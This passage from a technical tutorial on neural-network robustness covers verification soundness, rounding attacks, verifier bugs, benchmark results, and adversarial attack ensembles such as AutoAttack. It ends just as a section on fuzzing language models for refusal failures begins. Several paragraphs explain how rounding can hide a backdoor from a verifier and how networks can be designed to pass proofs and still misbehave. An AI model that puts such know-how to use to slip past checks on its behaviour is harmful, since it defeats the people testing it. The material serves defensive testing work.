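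Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a Euclidean (straight-line) radius of 0.5. The corners of a box with radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions are $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, so for the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet classifier, a distance of 0.5 covers only a box with $\varepsilon = 0.0013$, about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that classifier and run the network many times for each prediction.

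Conformal verification leaves the network unchanged but gives a weaker guarantee. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes it as NNV's fallback for networks with too many unstable neurons for exact analysis, and applies it to networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray. Its running time depends only on the network's running time, because it only needs the network's outputs for sampled inputs.

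If the tester takes the largest of $n$ sampled outputs as the limit, the probability that this limit covers less than a share $\delta$ of future outputs is at most $\delta^n$. With 300 samples and $\delta = 0.99$, this bound is about 5%. For a network with many outputs, the tester can reduce each sample to one number, its largest deviation from the average across all the outputs, and apply the same calculation to that number.

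The two guarantees differ most when an attacker chooses the input. Smoothing covers every input within the radius, with only a small chance that the guarantee is wrong because of an unlucky estimate of $p$. A conformal limit applies to inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the samples, so an attacker can search for inputs in the 1% it doesn't cover.

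## Checking whether a verified verdict can be trusted

A "proved" verdict from a verifier has no stated chance of error, unlike the results of randomised smoothing and conformal verification, but the network may still misbehave in use. The deployed program may round numbers that the proof treats as exact, the verifier may contain a bug, or the property being checked may leave out the inputs that matter.

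### Rounding

The soundness argument for abstract interpretation is about a network that computes with real numbers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ it can represent only even integers. Consider a network with one input $x$ between 0.5 and 1:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216), \qquad z = h - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

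In exact arithmetic, the ReLU is always on and $z = x$, so the property "$z \ge 0.5$" is true. In 32-bit arithmetic, $x + 16{,}777{,}216$ rounds to 16,777,216 for every $x$ in the region, so the output is always 0 and every input violates the property. Verifiers typically merge an always-on ReLU with the next layer to save time. Here, merging cancels the two constants, which removes the rounding error from the calculation.

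Proofs about ordinary trained networks can fail in the same way, as Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that hands the property to the solver Gurobi as an optimisation problem. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a verified image until MIPVerify can only just prove the network robust around it. Changing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
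2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the region where the correct class has its smallest lead over the others.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, keeping those that reduce the lead, until the real network misclassifies the image.

They ran this on 64 images with five PyTorch implementations of convolution and found a violation inside a region that MIPVerify had declared safe in 82 of the 320 cases. Violations occurred in 32 of the 64 cases with Winograd, a fast implementation that has larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the 256 cases with the other four. The same proof could therefore hold on one computer and fail on another.

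Few natural images lie this close to the limit of what a verifier can prove, so such failures should rarely happen by accident. Looser bounds also make them less likely. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its over-approximation leaves a margin that absorbs small errors. This margin does not protect against an attacker who supplies the network as well as the input. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly verified as robust, and found violations with all five implementations.

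In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor in a neural network from the verifier MIPVerify. The network behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's chosen trigger, and MIPVerify fails to detect the difference. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how an attacker can design a network that misbehaves only in one computing environment. The attack works because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, which can vary with the hardware and software. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding $x$, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 from left to right can give 0 for a small nonzero $x$, while adding the two constants first gives $x$. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore argues that verifiers should check the deployed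 program instead of the ideal network.

### Faulty verifiers

A bug in a verifier can go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody knows the correct verdict for most hard properties. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported every property in a vision transformer benchmark as proved. No other tool could find a violation, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created properties with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. They choose a random point near a corner of an input region and train a network to misclassify it, while also training the network against PGD so that it classifies the rest of the region correctly. The wrong class should score only slightly higher than the correct one at that point, with a target margin of 0.01, because a larger margin would make the point easier to find. The two goals conflict, and training on new attacks tends to undo what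 the network learned from old ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together.

They then searched each region with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. They kept a planted counterexample only if neither search found a violation in its region. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. A verifier that reports "proved" for any of these regions is wrong. The benchmark also includes regions without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume every property is false.

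Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per property. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
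| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | none |

The last two tools did not support the vision transformers, which account for the other 20 counterexamples. A zero is also weaker evidence for a tool that proves few properties. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary properties, while the 2024 version of Marabou proved 45%.

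α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap. With values $a, b, c, d$ and windows of two, it would bound the averages of $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ even if the network also averaged $(b, c)$. The developers have fixed the bug. Until then, a tester who confirmed a result from one tool with the other would have gained little, because both relied on the same faulty code. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

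VNN-COMP has since adopted its own version of the benchmark. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in it was false, so any "proved" verdict probably meant a bug. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. Ladner and colleagues report these results for its 60 properties:

| Tool | Proofs | Violations | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
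| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

Five tools proved exactly 14 properties, so probably 14 are true and 46 are false. NeuralSAT's eight penalties may not be for false proofs, because the organisers also penalise a tool that reports a violation without a valid counterexample. The two leading tools found most of the planted counterexamples, which makes the benchmark less useful for checking their bounds, because a tool that finds a violation doesn't have to attempt a proof.

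*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* supplies the opposite kind of test, with properties that are true by construction. One method starts the network with the function

$$x \mapsto t + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b),$$

which equals $t$ for every $x$ between $a$ and $b$. If the input region lies in that range, everything after this function receives a constant, however large and complicated the rest of the network is. A tool that reports a violation there must be wrong. The tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

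ACT can compare sampled runs with the computed bounds without knowing the right answers. Any value that falls outside its bounds by more than rounding error reveals a fault. Suppose the first ReLU of the two-input network has a true maximum of 2, but a bug leads ACT to compute an upper bound of 1.5. About one random input in 32 gives the ReLU a value above 1.5, so 100 samples would expose the bug with a probability of 96%. If the faulty bound were 1.99, only one input in 80,000 would give a value above it, and 100 samples would almost certainly miss the bug. A tester could improve the odds by using PGD or a fuzzer to push each neuron towards its bounds.

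This check did not prevent ten penalised answers in VNN-COMP 2026, though some of these may be invalid counterexamples. ACT did not enter the competition's SoundnessBench. Its reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties are doubtful, and would be easy to investigate with the 20 counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted in such networks.

### Which counterexamples count

When one verifier answers "proved" and another reports a violation, *DelBugV* (2023) runs the network on the reported input to find out which tool is faulty. If the output breaks the condition, the fault is in the tool that answered "proved"; otherwise, it is in the one that reported the violation. DelBugV then shrinks the network while preserving the faulty tool's error, which makes the bug easier to locate.

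Rounding complicates this procedure. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a small tolerance. A tolerance on the inputs enlarges the region and can make a true property false. On the two-input network, "$y \le 2$" is true, but the input (1.00001, 0) lies just outside the region and gives 2.00002. If one tool proved the property and another refuted it with this input, the organisers could count both answers as correct.

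The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs. The organisers run the submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and ignore the output the tool reported. If the new output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that answered "proved" receives a penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the result cannot be used to penalise a tool that answered "proved".

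This compromise is sensible, but it still lets contradictory answers both earn points. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, which is within $10^{-4}$ of violating "$y \le 2$". A tool that reports this input as a violation gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proves the property. The rule also protects a false proof if the only known counterexamples are borderline. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the software.

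### Properties that leave out what matters

A correct proof may not cover the inputs that matter. Adding fog to an image of a digit, shifting it by one pixel or rotating it by a few degrees produces an image far outside the box with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ around the original. A network can therefore be provably robust to every pattern of faint noise and still misclassify all three.

A tester can write properties for such changes, but they are harder to set up. The benchmark MetaRoom projects a three-dimensional scene onto the camera and computes the range of each pixel as the camera moves. A typical property covers a rotation of 0.00025 degrees either way, so covering a full degree would take 2,000 proofs for each image. Another VNN-COMP benchmark puts a second network, which draws slanted versions of a digit, in front of a digit classifier. Each property limits the numbers that control the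 slant. Six tools decided all 72 of these properties. The proofs cover only images that the drawing network can produce, so their relevance to real slanted digits depends on how realistic its drawings are.

Proofs about test images also cover very few of the inputs a network will receive in use. A new handwritten digit should almost never fall inside a box with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ around a test image, because the two digits are bound to differ by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel along the edges of their strokes. Such a box fills at most $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$, of the space of possible MNIST images, though this figure exaggerates the problem because nearly all of that space is meaningless noise.

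Local proofs support a statistical claim about new images. Konstantin Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 test images at a radius of 2/255. If those images are a random sample of what the network will receive, its certified accuracy on all such images is between about 65% and 67%, with 95% confidence. The estimate no longer applies if the camera or the weather changes. It also doesn't show whether the prediction for a particular new image is stable. The developer would have to run the verifier on that image, and a proof of stability wouldn't show that the prediction is correct.

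The mismatch can also produce false alarms, which no improvement to the verifier can prevent. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that a domain expert may not regard a reported robustness violation as a real one. An extreme example is the grey image that lies within a radius of 0.5 of every digit.

### Remedies and their cost

Verifiers usually protect against rounding errors by rounding outward, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the one-input network above, the bounds on $h$ become 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so $z$ lies between 0 and 2. The verifier then returns "unknown" for "$z \ge 0.5$", which is right because the deployed network outputs 0. DeepZ and DeepPoly round outward. PyRAT guarantees floating-point soundness only on CPUs, so a tester who needs this guarantee may have to give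 up the speed of a GPU.

Outward rounding covers only the sequence of operations the verifier assumes. If the verifier merges the two layers first, it still gets bounds of 0.5 and 1. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations of the network their results apply to. They reject the easier solution of proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because there is no general limit on how large the error can be.

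Another approach is to remove rounding errors from the network itself. Suppose every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the computer's error is at most $E$ and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. With $s_0 = s_1 = 1/16$, the multiples are 1/256 apart, so rounding removes any error below 1/512. This makes the network coarser, and researchers know less about training coarse networks to be robust. The traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP are an extreme case of such coarseness, and no tool proved any property of them.

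Machine-checked layer rules address a different source of error, the mathematics inside the verifier. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduced a small programming language for writing such rules. An automatic solver then checks each one. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, it has to establish that

$$\max(0, h) \le \frac{u(h - l)}{u - l} \quad \text{whenever } l < 0 < u \text{ and } l \le h \le u.$$

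If a programmer types $u$ instead of $l$ in the numerator, the solver can return the counterexample $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $h = 1$, where the faulty rule gives an upper bound of 0 although the ReLU outputs 1. In an experiment with random mistakes of this kind, such as a minus for a plus or a minimum for a maximum, the checker found every unsound rule. This usually took less than a second for basic operations.

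*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents the checker, ProveSound, and proves that any rule that passes is sound for every network within the check's size limits. The experiments with faulty rules used up to 2,048 inputs for a weighted sum but only ten for max pooling. The guarantee also covers only the rule, so a verifier can still compute wrong bounds if it applies a correct rule for averages to the wrong neurons, as auto_LiRPA did.

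Writing a sound rule for a new type of layer takes expert work. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to do it. One model proposes several rules in ConstraintFlow's language, and a second repairs any that contain programming errors. ProveSound then checks whether the rules are sound. If none is, the system calculates how far each one is from soundness and gives the first model the closest one and a counterexample. It repeats this until a rule passes or the attempts run out.

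Gu and colleagues demonstrate the method on HardSigmoid, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from −3 to 3 and is flat elsewhere. They knew of no published DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for all inputs, so the model could not simply copy one. They report that the method matches handwritten rules for common functions and finds precise new ones for others. The language model's mistakes do not threaten soundness, because every rule must pass ProveSound's check. But a sound rule can still have bounds too loose to be useful, so someone has to measure how tight they are.

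Proof certificates are the strongest check, because they let a tester confirm a verdict without trusting the verifier. A counterexample serves as the certificate for a violation, while the certificate for a proof lists the cases from branch and bound, with a short calculation for each. For example, one case in the proof of $y \le 2.5$ on the two-input network has both ReLUs on and $y = 2x_1$. A counterexample there would need $2x_1 > 2.5$, but doubling the input limit $x_1 \le 1$ gives $2x_1 \le 2$. The certificate for this case is the multiplier 2. A small, separate program can confirm the contradiction in exact arithmetic and check that the cases cover the whole region.

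Certificates can be very large because every final case needs an entry. At 100 bytes per case, the quadrotor proof with 1.1 billion cases would take about 110 gigabytes. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing methods work only with particular verifiers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2026) extends certificates to verifiers that first simplify the network. These certificates need one proof about the simplified network and another that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. Ladner and colleagues name certificates for every "proved" verdict as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Such certificates would also settle doubts about tools such as Vibecheck, whose code an AI agent wrote, since the checker would test each proof regardless of who programmed the verifier.

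A certificate removes the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic only if the proof models the deployed computation, and it cannot correct a badly chosen property.

### What to ask of a verification report

A reader who has to rely on a verification report should ask for:

- The exact network and property files, along with any steps that happen outside the network, such as rescaling an image.
- How the testers chose the examples, and how many properties were violated or undecided. A list of proofs alone could come from a selection of easy images.
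- The number format, hardware and software of the deployed network, and whether the verifier's bounds allow for rounding on that system.
- The smallest margin among the proved properties. The largest lead that Jia and Rinard overcame with tiny random changes was 0.00032, so a margin of 0.5 is much more reassuring than one of 0.000001, provided that nobody designed the network to deceive the verifier.
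- The verifier's results on planted counterexamples in networks with the same types of layers, or confirmation from a second tool that does not share its code for computing bounds.
- A certificate for each proof if the verifier can produce one, and for each violation the input itself, with the output that the deployed system gives for it.

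## Choosing between fuzzing, verification and adversarial attacks

Suppose a developer wants to know how robust an image classifier is on CIFAR-10 when every pixel value can move by up to 8/255. Each of the 10,000 test images gives one local robustness property. An attack, a fuzzer and a verifier can all work on these properties, but they need different access and produce different results:

| | Adversarial attack | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Verification |
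|---|---|---|---|
| Result | usually one violation per image | a collection of violations | a proof, a violation or "unknown" |
| Access | gradients, or only class scores for some attacks | neuron activations, and gradients for some mutations | all weights, and a sound rule for every layer |
| Definition of failure | a loss that grows towards a violation | a property or another oracle | a written property |
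| Typical effort | hundreds to thousands of runs of the network per image | one minute for about 100 properties in ACT | from under a second to 1,000 seconds or more per image |
| If no violation turns up | the property may still be false | the property may still be false | the property is either proved or undecided |

### Bounds from both sides

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the box around them. It is usually too expensive to compute exactly, but attacks and proofs limit it from opposite sides. An image on which an attack succeeds cannot count as robust, so the share that survives, the attacked accuracy, is an upper bound. An image with a proof must count, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

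$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{attacked} \;\le\; \text{ordinary accuracy}.$$

The same reasoning works for any list of properties. Take "$y \le 3.5$", "$y \le 2.5$", "$y \le 1.99$" and "$y \le 1.5$" on the two-input network. Linear bounds without splitting prove only the first, and PGD refutes the last two. The share of true properties is therefore between 25% and 50%. (It is 50%, because "$y \le 2.5$" is true.)

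Current figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from three sources. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers attacked with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). For *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with several methods, then attacked each version and tried to verify it. The last row is Konstantin Kaulen's standard network from VNN-COMP 2026.

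| Network | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Leaderboard, top network in April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% | not reported |
| Seven layers, trained against PGD | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| Seven layers, certified training (MTL-IBP) | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Kaulen's network (MTL-IBP) | 57.2% | at most 36.8% | 35.5% |

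The best attacked accuracy, 73.7%, and the best certified accuracy, 35.5%, belong to different networks, so they don't bound the same quantity. The leaderboard's top network is very large, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. Its robust accuracy is at most 73.7%, and nobody has published a useful lower bound. The robust accuracy of Kaulen's network is between 35.5% and 36.8%, because the verifier decided all but 1.3% of the images.

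The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because only the training differs. Both networks classify about 36% of images correctly under attack. The one trained against PGD is 24 percentage points more accurate on unchanged images, but it has no guarantee of robustness. A developer has to decide whether a proof is worth that loss of accuracy, and for a photo-sorting program it clearly isn't.

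The figure "about 0%" comes from only ten images. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten, and it proved none of them robust. If those ten were a random sample, a certified accuracy of up to 26% would still be plausible. The true figure is probably much lower, because bounds on ordinary networks are very loose at this radius.

How much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be provable also depends on the images and the radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, one certified-training method gave a network with 98.6% ordinary accuracy, 94.7% accuracy under attack and 94.0% certified accuracy. The network trained against PGD had 99.4% ordinary accuracy and 93.8% accuracy under attack. Certified training here lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points and raised accuracy under attack by 0.9 points.

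### How attacks fail without warning

When an attack finds nothing, the tester sees the same result whether the network is robust or the attack has malfunctioned. One cause is the loss. PGD usually increases the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. With class scores $z_i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

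If $p_y$ rounds to 1 and every other $p_i$ rounds to 0, the gradient is zero. Suppose a network has two classes and scores the correct one 2 points higher, which gives the wrong class a probability of 12%. Multiplying all scores by 100 raises the lead to 200 points and lowers that probability to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit floating point. Every prediction stays the same, so the network is as robust as before, but PGD can no longer change the input.

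Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.3% accuracy. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss only lowered its accuracy to 79.7%, which made it look almost perfectly robust, but their full ensemble of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are zero or misleading even though violations exist. Operations with sudden jumps can cause it. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch which neurons stay active. One such network had 79.3% accuracy, and its developers reported 52.4% under attack. One of AutoAttack's four component attacks did not change any predictions, but the full ensemble reduced accuracy to 18.5%. RobustBench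 now lists 7.4% after further attacks.

An attack can also miss violations because of poor settings. Suppose the loss along one input rises to a peak at 0.45 and then falls, and violations exist only between 0.4 and 0.5. Starting from 0 with a fixed step of 0.3, PGD moves to 0.3 and then alternates between 0.6 and 0.3 forever. More iterations would not help, but halving the step at 0.3 would take it to 0.45. A reported count of 1,000 PGD steps is therefore little evidence of a thorough search.

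### Ensembles of attacks

AutoAttack reduces these risks by running four attacks whose weaknesses differ:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best input so far.
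- Targeted Auto-PGD uses a different loss and tries to reach each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classification.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the class scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

The loss behind the second attack is the difference of logits ratio, "logits" being another name for class scores. Its untargeted form is

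$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the others 3 and 1, the value is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so the trick that stops ordinary PGD has no effect on this loss.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Testing an image that survives all four takes roughly 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 runs of the network without gradients. The tester doesn't have to tune anything.

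Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Single attacks were far less dependable. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced one network's accuracy only from 93.5% to 89.5%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0.0%. Across all the networks, the targeted version was at most 12 points behind the best attack, but FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and the cross-entropy version up to 89.

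A fixed ensemble of attacks still misses some violations. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated, which for some networks is well below their accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to the leaderboard's top network. The modified network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but it ranks second because its accuracy fell to 73.1% when attackers replaced the added operation with a smooth substitute to compute gradients. Another network, which contains a block that solves a differential equation, fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when attackers reused violations they had computed on the ordinary network it was built from.

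These are adaptive attacks, each designed by someone who studied the particular network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and a check that each has converged, but it still uses AutoAttack as its measure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates part of this work with a program that assembles the ensemble from a pool of attacks. The program can choose only from existing attacks, so a person still needs to examine a new kind of network.

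A certified accuracy also limits how much an attack can overestimate a network's robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the most robust MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. FAB alone gave 96.84%, an overestimate of at least 2.88 points, while AutoAttack's was at most 0.64. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is about as small for the certified seven-layer CIFAR-10 network above. But both networks came from certified training, which according to Mao and colleagues makes the loss surface less fragmented and so probably easier to search. The gap could be much larger for the leaderboard's top network.

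### What a fuzzer adds to PGD

ACT's fuzzer applies PGD in half of its rounds, so a tester might reasonably ask why they shouldn't run PGD alone. Yang and colleagues found that fuzzing and PGD expose different failures, which may be a reason to use both. But ACT's other two mutations stay inside the same box that PGD searches, and Zhang and Sui do not measure whether those mutations find different violations there.

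The case for fuzzing is stronger for systems without usable gradients. The traffic-sign networks round their activations to 1 or −1, and the slope of this step function is zero except at the jump. Noise and boundary mutations only require running the network forwards. However, the same is true of Square Attack, and a fuzzer needs access to the activations to measure coverage. A tester who can see only a system's outputs therefore can't use PGD or measure coverage, and is left with random mutation.

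Alternatively, a tester can attack or verify a neural network that imitates the system. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains such a network on the recorded behaviour of a physical system and its controller. Because the network may be wrong about the real system, the tester still has to try each counterexample on that system, and a proof about the network proves nothing about it.

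Handling many properties at once is convenient, but attacks also run in batches, and ACT's shared corpus is a drawback for measuring robust accuracy. Violating inputs have at least ten times the energy of inputs that only added coverage, so after 10,000 violations the fuzzer picks a given coverage-only input about once in 100,000 draws. At the 524 candidates per second that ACT reached on CIFAR-100, that is about once every three minutes, and the whole run lasts only one minute. An image that looks robust may therefore have received almost no testing, whereas AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every image it has not yet broken.

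ACT's gradient rounds are also weaker outside classification. They increase the cross-entropy if the seed has a correct label, but otherwise they increase the variance of the outputs. For the ACAS Xu property that limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, increasing the variance of the five scores might raise or lower that score. PGD works much better with a loss derived from the property itself.

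DNNF, a search tool by David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matt Dwyer, gets such a loss by turning each property into a robustness problem. For example, to test "$y \le 1.5$" on the two-input network, one can add a layer that outputs two class scores, 1.5 and $y$. The property is false exactly when some input makes the second score higher. Any standard attack can search for that input, though DNNF never reports a proof that none exists. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), DNNF also handles conditions that relate outputs to inputs, such as $y > x$.

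### Comparisons on the same networks

Gradient attacks caused more failures than coverage-guided fuzzing in the experiments of Yan and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, but results in the 2026 competition were more mixed. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple, whose only search method is PGD, found 33 violations, and ACT, which uses fuzzing, found 14. On the sentence classifier safeNLP, SuperSimple found 662 and ACT found 585. On ACAS Xu, ACT found more, with 46 against SuperSimple's 38. These numbers do not measure fuzzing alone, because ACT also splits properties into cases and Ladner and colleagues do not report how much of its search was fuzzing.

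None of these comparisons isolates the effect of coverage. Zhang and Sui's experiments don't either, and they also lack a version that runs only PGD. A fair test would compare how many properties three programs refute with the same mutations and the same number of network runs. One would keep inputs that add coverage, another would keep inputs at random, and the third would always restart from the original image. Until someone runs this test, testers should treat coverage guidance as a plausible idea and use it only in addition to a strong attack.

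Across the competition's main track, SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982). On image classifiers with ordinary activations, PGD found almost as many violations as α,β-CROWN, with equal counts on CIFAR-100 and 35 against 38 on TinyImageNet. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hid the counterexamples from PGD, PGD found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. Splitting can therefore also find violations that following the gradient misses.

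### Dividing the work on vision transformers

The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP shows how attacks and verification can complement each other, because its designers used both to select the properties. They began with CIFAR-10 test images and a perturbation radius of 1/255. They removed every image for which PGD found a violation, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. This allowed up to 100,000 gradient steps per image, about fifty times as many as AutoAttack takes. They also removed images whose properties could easily be proved with simple CROWN-style bounds. From the rest, they picked 100 images at random for each of two networks and set a limit of 100 seconds per property.

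The remaining properties need a full verifier. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and left 77 undecided. No tool found a violation, which suggests that the long PGD search had removed most of the false properties, but some of the 77 could still be false.

A tester can use the same filter to save time. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly. PGD breaks 20 of them and simple bounds prove 60 robust, so the slower verifier only has to check the remaining 20. If it proves 12 of those robust, the network is robust on at least 72 and at most 80 of the 100 images. Reporting only the verifier's 60% success rate on the hard cases would understate the network's robustness. The competition's 61.5% is a figure of this kind, and readers cannot convert it into a certified accuracy because Ladner and colleagues do not give the number of images removed at each stage.

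### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the property and its input region. If nobody can, run a fuzzer that looks for disagreement between networks or for changed answers after harmless transformations. A verifier has nothing to prove in this case.
2. Attack the property, whatever the size of the network. For a classifier with available gradients, use AutoAttack. For other properties, run PGD on a loss that measures the distance to a violation. If only the outputs are available, use Square Attack or random mutations. If the attack finds a violation, fix the network or reconsider the property before spending more.
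3. Be suspicious of a very good result. Check what share of the gradient entries is zero, and whether an attack without gradients does better than one with them. Raise the radius as well: at 0.5, every image can become the same grey square, so an attack that still fails on most images is broken. If the network contains rounding, randomness or an unusual layer, design an attack for it.
4. Consider the cost of a failure. If a wrong answer is merely annoying, stop here and report the attacked accuracy as an upper bound. If failures matter but nobody will choose inputs maliciously, draw independent samples from realistic inputs and apply the rule of three.
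5. If a failure could injure someone, or an attacker could profit from one, and the weights are available, try to prove the property. A complete verifier should finish if CROWN leaves about 30 unstable neurons or fewer, and often also on a controller with a handful of inputs. For an image classifier with millions of parameters, try a few dozen properties first.
6. If most of these remain undecided, more computing time will rarely be enough. Reduce the radius if the application allows it, retrain the network with certified training, or deploy a smoothed classifier. Another option is to use the network only where the proof succeeds and a simpler system elsewhere, as Airbus did with its look-up table.
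7. Use a fuzzer for what the box leaves out, such as fog and blur, and to collect failures for retraining. It is also a reasonable second search when step 3 has cast doubt on the gradients.

When computing time is limited, it is better to verify a random sample of images than to cut the time for each one. Verification of Kaulen's standard network at 8/255 timed out on 134 of 10,000 images after 1,000 seconds each, which used about 37 hours of computing without a result. A random sample of 500 would include about seven timeouts, taking about two hours in total, and would be enough to estimate the certified accuracy to within about four percentage points. The attack can still cover all 10,000 images.

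## Fuzzing language models

A large language model (LLM) is a transformer network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers may want to know whether it refuses to help with a crime however someone words the request. Fuzzing can search for violations of such a requirement, but every step of the loop has to change.

### What changes when the input is text

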